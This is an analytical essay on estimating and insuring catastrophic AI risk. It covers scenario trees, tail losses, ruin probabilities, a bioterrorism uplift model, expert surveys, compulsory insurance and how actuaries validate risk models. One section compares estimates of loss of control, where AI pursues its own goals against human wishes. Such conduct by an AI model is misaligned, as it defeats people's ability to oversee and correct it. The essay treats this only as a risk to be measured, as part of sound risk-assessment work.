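Scenario trees divide the event into steps. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a simple version:

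P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If the three steps on one route to a catastrophe have probabilities of 50%, 2% and 10%, each given the steps before it, the route has a probability of 0.1%. Three independent routes with that probability would bring the total to about 0.3%. Laying the routes out as a tree makes it easier to see where two experts disagree. But a tree includes only the routes that someone thought of, so if one is missing, the total is too low even when every number is right. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider this reliance on listed routes a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings.

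### When the tail dominates

A 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss adds $10 billion to the expected annual loss. Losses of that size are possible, since *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year and would cost $10 trillion, while all other AI losses average $5 billion a year. The catastrophe then makes up two thirds of the expected annual loss. It barely affects the 1-in-200-year loss, but it occurs in a fifth of the worst 0.5% of outcomes, so the average loss across those outcomes, called the tail value at risk, is at least $2 trillion.

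Uncertainty about the probability raises the expected loss further. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible, their average is 0.37% and the expected loss is $37 billion a year. About 90% of that comes from the 1% figure, so using only the middle figure would understate the expected loss by almost three quarters.

### Limiting the probability of ruin

Expected loss in dollars stops making sense for human extinction. At $10 million per death, eight billion deaths would cost $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. But the $10 million reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Comparing expected losses with expected profits would also allow a developer to keep risking extinction as long as the expected profits were large enough.

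Actuaries have another way to think about losses that end everything. They calculate an insurer's probability of ruin, the chance that claims exhaust its money, and keep that probability below a limit. The limit has to account for how often the risk recurs:

| Yearly probability of ruin | Probability over a century |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Insurance regulators can accept a 0.5% chance of insolvency a year because a failed insurer's customers can usually move to another one. For a whole society, the same annual risk would mean a 39% chance of ruin over a century.

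The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, has applied this thinking to climate change. The University of Exeter's announcement, *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate ‘ruin’*, describes a joint report that defines ruin as the point past which global society can no longer adapt. The report proposes assessing "Planetary Solvency" across several ecological threats and planning for the worst case. The announcement gives no maximum probability of ruin.

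A government might decide to accept at most a 1% chance of ruin from AI per century, or about 0.01% a year. If ten developers shared that equally, each could add 0.001% a year. No developer could prove from its record that it met this limit, because that would take about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. The government could still use the limit to reject a model with an estimated risk of 0.1% a year, since the model would exceed the limit even if that estimate were ten times too high.

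### Estimates in bands

Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and offers few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues try to fill that gap with a workbook that asks assessors for rough likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities. Most bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The workbook also has six severity levels, from at least one death to at least 500 million. Assessors work through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, write scenarios for how each could cause harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A table then converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

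Bands discourage false precision, but some of the workbook's rules discard information that decision-makers need. If the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the risk level stays at 8, so a safeguard that removed 90% of the risk would appear to do nothing. The summary also reports the highest level among the scenarios instead of combining their risks. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 1%, but the summary would give all ten the same level as one alone.

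The severity table also seems to contain an error. The three lowest levels use a value of $10 million per death. At that rate, the 40,000 deaths in the fourth level would equal $400 billion, but the table gives $40 billion.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a rough answer to an important question is better than a precise answer to a narrow one. For the largest catastrophes, they think a plausible path to the disaster and an enormous possible loss can justify action without an accurate probability. This reasoning works for cheap precautions but helps less with expensive ones, whose value may depend on whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

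### A model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom security measures would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

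Righetti then imagines an AI that enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps attackers plan. These are the estimates without further safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out the technical work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
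| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the estimated chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely than biologists with doctorates to attempt an attack.

Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. The 12,000 is the difference between two medians from a simulation, 2,000 deaths a year without the AI and 14,000 with it, but an expected loss should use the mean. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, ranges this wide imply means about four times as high, or 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, worth more than $400 billion.

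Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave somewhat lower estimates, in which the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they had seen the analysis before making their estimates. The estimates mentioned earlier from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* were higher, but they covered any large human-caused epidemic.

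Experiments can test some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted its results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together.

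The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory success, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. At that rate, an elevenfold improvement would make an outbreak about 2.8 times as likely, compared with seven times in Righetti's estimate. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the AI in Righetti's estimate also helps with planning and the forecasters considered every kind of human-caused outbreak. But the gap suggests that how often laboratory skill leads to attacks deserves as much study as the skill itself.

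### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the survey, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers.

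On average, experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 of the 24 AI risks if organisations and governments took no further measures. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both figures fell to 12%, but the estimates for all 24 risks remained at 5% or more.

These figures seem less extraordinary given that the definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss above $100 billion, as well as more than a million deaths. That loss is about ten times what the NotPetya worm cost in 2017, by Trout's figure. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a very costly worm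 rather than mass death.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the 24 risks are correlated, so it can't be calculated from their probabilities alone. If the 18 largest risks were independent, it would be 85% or more. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because the risks are probably correlated.

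The respondents were also specialists in AI risk who rated only their own areas, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The respondents disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The survey is therefore better evidence of which risks specialists would tackle first than of how likely each risk is.

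### How far loss-of-control estimates differ

The survey's closest category to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Saeri and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments, which asked about AI as a whole and about much worse outcomes:

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, no further measures | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm | Five years | about 17% |
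| Expert survey, practical measures | The same | Five years | 9% |
| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction | This century | about 3% |

Much of the spread could arise because the estimates are for different outcomes. If each tenfold increase in deaths made a catastrophe three times rarer, a 9% chance of a million deaths would imply about a 0.4% chance of 800 million, close to the top of the tournaments' range. But nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the number of deaths rises, and even the tournament figures differ from each other by a factor of 35.

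There is a reasonable case that publishing such numbers does harm. A figure like 9% looks like a measured frequency, although Saeri and colleagues say it only summarises expert beliefs. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another. No one can check the estimates against past events, and a shared method does not guarantee agreement. Righetti notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions.

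The usual argument for estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is that decisions imply one anyway. Suppose a government approves an AI system that brings $10 billion a year in benefits and whose only serious danger is a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the government is weighing expected benefits against expected losses, it must think the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. Leaving that assumption unstated doesn't remove it, and makes the decision harder to criticise.

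Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are doubtful, but they can still inform a decision if we ask how wrong they would have to be to change it. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $10 trillion loss is worth buying if that chance is above 0.001%. If the safeguard costs $50 billion a year instead, the chance must be above 1%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 0.01% or 0.5% can therefore agree to buy the first safeguard and not the second.

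### Who could pay

Private insurers can pay for only a small part of the largest losses, and they may withdraw after a shock. Trout recalls that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, after which they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped because bank loans often required the cover, and the US government had to provide subsidised insurance or reinsurance.

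The American system for nuclear accidents spreads the cost over several layers. An operator's own insurance pays first, and then all operators contribute to a shared pool. Victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence. Suppose ten AI developers adopted similar layers, each with $500 million of private insurance and a promise to pay $1 billion into the pool after any member's accident:

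| Who pays | $100 billion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The pool | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The government or the victims | $89.5 billion | $9,989.5 billion |

The pool might also fail when victims needed it, because an AI catastrophe could frighten investors away from every developer at once and leave those developers unable to pay what they had promised. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this but tie up $10 billion.

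A government can raise far more money than insurers can, through borrowing and taxes. But if it promises to cover losses for free, developers have less reason to be careful. At a 0.1% yearly chance of the $10 trillion loss, a free guarantee would be worth almost $10 billion a year to whoever would otherwise bear the damage. The government could charge developers a fee based on their estimated risk, but no fee would help with losses too large for any state to repair.

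### The case for compulsory cover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the main benefit of catastrophe insurance would be prevention. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion of damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe. Developers are also racing one another, and each pays the full cost of safety research that helps its competitors. An insurer is not in that race and has reason to inspect its customers and demand safeguards.

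Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they don't, the government could require catastrophe cover and have insurers provide it through a joint company. The requirement would apply only to a few major developers and only to catastrophic risks. It would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary that covers only its parent, because such a subsidiary isn't an independent check.

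Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare risk with little data, but weaker evidence that they reduce the risk, because government regulators were also working on nuclear safety.

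Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes, doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in ways that encourage firms to reduce them. They draw on the history of cyber insurance, and Trout concedes some of its problems. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the policyholder so that the findings couldn't be used as evidence of negligence. This lowered the insurer's legal risk but made it harder for the policyholder to prevent another attack.

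Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections. Liability without proof of negligence would remove much of the reward for hiding mistakes. Even a crude premium would discourage reckless growth if it rose with the scale of a developer's business.

These remedies are sensible, but a catastrophe insurer might never see a claim to learn from, whereas cyber insurers had thousands. The insurer's financial stake would also be small. With a $50 billion limit and a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, it expects to pay $50 million a year, while society expects to lose $10 billion. The $1 trillion developer has twenty times as much to lose as its insurer. Compulsory cover therefore makes sense only if insurers judge the risk better than developers do, or can enforce rules that competing developers wouldn't adopt alone. Trout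 gives plausible reasons to expect both, including the overconfidence of young companies. But the members of a mutual might all prefer loose rules, so a regulator would still need to approve the mutual's standards.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) combines compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI with strict liability for some harms and larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risks. After a smaller accident, punitive damages could make a developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked, while it still had the money. For example, if an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected cost of that risk would be $1 billion, a hundred times the actual damage. To award that sum, a court would need evidence for the 1-in-10,000 probability, which records of near misses don't provide.

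## Checking a risk estimate and assigning the work

Someone who didn't build the risk estimate should check it before anyone uses it to set a premium or justify releasing an AI model. The reviewer can check the assumptions and arithmetic immediately, but testing the predictions requires waiting for outcomes, which takes far too long for the rarest losses.

### Reviewing the estimate

The attack model used earlier gives an expected annual loss of $99 million with AI (120 attackers × 25 attempts × 15% × $220,000). A reviewer should first confirm what this figure counts. It covers all economic damage from one kind of attack, including the $40 million expected without AI, so it measures neither insured claims nor uplift. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, the American standard on modelling, likewise begins by telling actuaries to understand a model's "intended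 purpose".

Next, the reviewer traces each input to data or to somebody's judgement, since even a published figure may be a judgement. Murray and colleagues found that sources on cybercrime often give widely different values for the same statistic, so any input that matters needs a second source.

The reviewer then changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. The ranges and sources here are invented:

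| Input | Source | Low and high values | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Judgement | 60 and 240 | $50 million to $198 million |
| Attempts per attacker | Police records | 20 and 30 | $79 million to $119 million |
| Chance of success | Tests and judgement | 10% and 20% | $66 million to $132 million |
| Damage per success | Insurance claims | $180,000 and $260,000 | $81 million to $117 million |

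If the four ranges express the same confidence and the inputs are independent, the number of attackers accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty, measured as the variance of the logarithm of the total. It is also the only input not based on any data. More claims data would barely improve this estimate, so any additional research money should go to counting attackers. In SaferAI's nine models, by contrast, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

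Changing one input at a time understates how far the total could move. The loss is $22 million with every input at its low value and $374 million with every input at its high value. The Actuarial Standards Board warns that assumptions can each look reasonable but still produce an unreasonable total if they are all biased in the same direction.

Changing the inputs won't reveal a missing part of the model, so the reviewer also has to change the model's structure. In this example, the loss falls to $66 million if firms improve their defences in response to AI, and increases to $164 million if all four factors rise together. Both changes shift the loss at least as much as any of the last three inputs in the table can.

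The last step is to compare the result with an independent estimate, which is hard to get. One expert reviewed each of SaferAI's baseline models, and SaferAI typically accepted the changes that expert suggested. But Murray and colleagues concede that seeing a finished model may have biased reviewers toward its numbers. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then reconcile them, which takes more time. A quicker substitute is for the reviewer to write down a rough total before seeing the model.

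A comparison between a language model's estimates and those of human experts has to cover the total risk as well as its components. SaferAI's model came close to the experts on probabilities, but the experts' estimates of how much AI multiplies the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

### Signs of trouble

A reviewer can find some errors in an estimate before the outcome is known. If experts give 90% ranges that don't overlap, such as 5 to 20 gangs and 50 to 200, at most one range can contain the true number. If half the panel gives each range, at least half the ranges are wrong, and the panel is overconfident whatever the true number is. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and studied the spread of their answers because it was too early to grade them. A range for next year that is narrower than the usual year-to-year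 change also suggests overconfidence.

Estimated risk should also not fall as the AI becomes more capable, unless someone can explain why. SaferAI's results included such falls, partly because of ranges that were too narrow. Its language model sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said this AI could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily, but this is less reassuring because they saw all the tasks at once and may have made their answers rise in order.

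### Scoring forecasts

About 90% of outcomes should fall inside an estimator's 90% ranges. If only 16 out of 20 do, chance is a reasonable explanation, since a well-calibrated estimator would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. The same estimator would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If all 20 depend on the speed of AI progress, they may provide only about as much evidence as two or three independent questions. The reviewer should also check the width of the ranges, because an estimator can reach 90% by giving nine out of ten questions ranges that are almost certain to contain the outcome and the tenth a range that is almost certain to miss it.

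Tests with few tasks can miss real errors. Lorenz and Fritz compared language models' predicted success rates on hacking benchmarks with the actual rates. On two benchmarks where each score was based on 40 tasks, chance could produce an average gap of around four percentage points, and no model's gap was detectably larger. On a benchmark with 1,507 tasks, chance could explain only 0.6 points. The models' gaps there were 2.1 to 4.5 points, so errors were detectable in every model's predictions.

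For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives 0.25 as the score for always answering 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* supplies some resolved forecasts. At the start of 2025, a survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. These are the median forecasts, with the scores worked out from them:

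| Risk rating | Forecast probability of a rise | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.26** |

The median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But three questions about one company's ratings are very little evidence. Changing the second forecast from 30% to 50% would have lowered the score to 0.18. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category.

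Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is often too easy to beat. In Lorenz and Fritz's pooled results, GPT-5.1 scored 0.129, about half that. But the AI agents it was judging solved only about a fifth of the tasks, so a forecaster who always answered with that average would have scored 0.163. GPT-5.1's score was about 20% better than this.

The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose one event occurs in 100 opportunities. A forecaster who said 1% each time scores 0.00990, and one who said 0.1% scores 0.00998, although the second estimate was too low by a factor of ten. A logarithmic score, which penalizes each forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, separates them better, with total penalties of 5.6 and 7.0.

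A reviewer should record the direction of errors as well as their size. On Cybench, one of the benchmarks SaferAI uses, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62% and the best result was 82%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 resolved questions from its existential risk tournament, also found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Some forecasts were too high, such as one for a coding benchmark where Epoch AI reports a forecast of 88% and a result of about 81%. Still, if a risk model takes its timing from forecasts like these, its dates for dangerous abilities will probably be too late.

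### Back-testing on past years

A reviewer can test a model on past data by hiding a year, fitting the model to the years before it, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Suppose an insurer had 40 claims in 2020, 44 in 2021 and 50 in 2022. One model predicts each later year's claims from the average of the previous three years. Another extends the average growth rate since 2020.

| Year | Actual claims | 90% range, three-year average | 90% range, growth trend |
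|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54 | 34–56 | 44–68 |
| 2024 | 62 | 38–61 | 47–73 |
| 2025 | 95 | 43–68 | 56–83 |

The growth model does better, but the 2025 count falls outside both models' ranges. If the growth model were right, a count of 95 or more would happen about once in 500 years. Either the rate has jumped or the claims aren't independent, and the insurer needs to find out which before pricing 2027. The ranges are also somewhat too narrow, because they include random variation in the count but not uncertainty in the estimated rate.

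Later information can easily invalidate a back-test. An analyst who picks the growth model after seeing this table can't count the table as evidence for it. The forecast for 2023 should use only the claims reported by the end of 2022. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak in many ways into back-tests of language models.

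### Testing a 1-in-200-year loss

Suppose an insurer estimates its 1-in-200-year loss at $60 million, and annual losses stay below that for ten years. If the estimate is right, the chance of ten such years is 95%. If losses above $60 million actually come once every 50 years, the chance is still 82%, and at once every 20 years it is 60%. Ten years without a larger loss therefore do little to distinguish a sound estimate from a badly wrong one. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is no more than 0.5%, the insurer would need about 600 years without a loss above $60 million, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

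The insurer can test less extreme predictions from the same model. Losses should exceed its 1-in-5-year figure in about two years out of ten. If they exceed it in five or more, the model is probably wrong, because that would happen only 3% of the time if the model were right. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the model is right, because two models can agree about ordinary years and differ enormously about extreme losses.

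Reviewers can therefore learn more about the tail by testing assumptions about its causes. They can run a real event, such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, through the model and compare the modelled losses with actual claims. They can ask a sample of policyholders which AI model and cloud service they depend on, and check the answers against the insurer's records. They can also run a drill to see how long firms take to switch suppliers. The 0.5% figure would still be a judgement even if every test succeeded.

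### What professional standards require

American actuaries already have to do much of this. Under the modelling standard, in force since October 2020, an actuary should test a model and validate its results whenever somebody's reliance on those results has a material effect. The Actuarial Standards Board says validation "may include" sensitivity tests, comparison with past results, held-out data and alternative models, but it sets no pass mark. The actuary must disclose in the report the model's purpose, its known weaknesses, any material inconsistencies among its assumptions, and how far they relied on experts and on other people's models.

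Actuaries turned to catastrophe simulations built by scientists and engineers after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 showed that past claims were a severely inadequate basis for setting rates. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021), the Actuarial Standards Board's standard for these models, tells an actuary who uses one to understand its basic parts, learn how experts have validated it and where they disagree, and consider whether the historical data represent the full range of outcomes that current knowledge suggests. The actuary should also keep up with developments that could change the model. In late 2026 that surely means asking a cyber vendor what it has changed in its model since the release of Claude Mythos.

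The catastrophe standard excludes models of operational risk. It seems to cover an insurer's model of a single AI failure that affects thousands of policyholders, but not a bank's model of its own outages, which would fall under the general modelling standard. Both standards bind only actuaries, so an AI developer whose engineers estimate the risk of a release has no duty to follow either.

Britain has no actuarial standard specific to cyber risk. *Actuaries managing Cyber Risk* (Marshall, 2024), a review for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, found that members rely on their general code of conduct, which requires competence and clear communication, and on general technical standards. Some participants wanted more support. *Regulatory response to cyber risk review* (Sanderson, 2024) advised the institute's regulatory board that a cyber standard would be disproportionate because actuaries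 have a limited role in this work compared with other experts.

### Who should do which part

Some actuaries want a larger role. *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance* (Bhattacharyya, 2025) argues that they already question data, test models, explain uncertainty to company boards and answer to a professional code. These are good reasons to have an actuary on the team but weaker reasons to put one in charge, and the profession's own evidence counts against doing so. Marshall calls cyber risk "not a core competency of actuaries". When asked who did the cyber work, participants in that small review split evenly between "mainly other experts" and a mix, and none said mainly actuaries. The Australian Actuaries Institute says that most actuaries aren't experts in catastrophe modelling either and will usually have to rely on others.

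In the example above, an actuary can show that the number of attackers drives the total, but needs a security specialist to say whether 240 is plausible. A sensible division would be:

| Question | Who should lead | What an actuary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks could work, and who would try them? | Security specialists | Checks for overlaps and double counting |
| What can the AI do, and do its safeguards hold? | AI evaluators | Sample sizes and margins of error |
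| How likely are events with no record? | Forecasters and specialists together | Scoring and combining the answers |
| How large are the losses, and how do they accumulate? | Actuaries | |

Forecasters and specialists should work on the question together because neither group has shown that it should answer alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise. One named person should still sign the final estimate, and an actuary suits that role because the profession can discipline a member who signs carelessly.

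Actuaries have few visible ties to AI safety bodies. The clearest is that the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) has belonged since early 2024 to an AI consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The consortium develops guidelines and testing environments for safe AI, and its subjects include risk management and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute also had 16 AI research projects under way in March, but they mainly covered insurers' and actuaries' own use of AI, on topics such as fairness, pricing and retirement planning, rather than attacks or catastrophes.

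Karthik Ramakrishnan, founder of the AI insurer Armilla, told Drabik that actuaries could help work out how a client's AI will fail and what the failure would cost. He was describing a possible role for actuaries rather than an existing team. Actuaries who model cyber losses are easier to find. One participant in Marshall's review had rebuilt a model of everyday cyber losses to adjust for how well a company's technology could limit the damage once an attack had begun. Engineers helped build the part that estimates severity, and data scientists helped build the part that estimates frequency.
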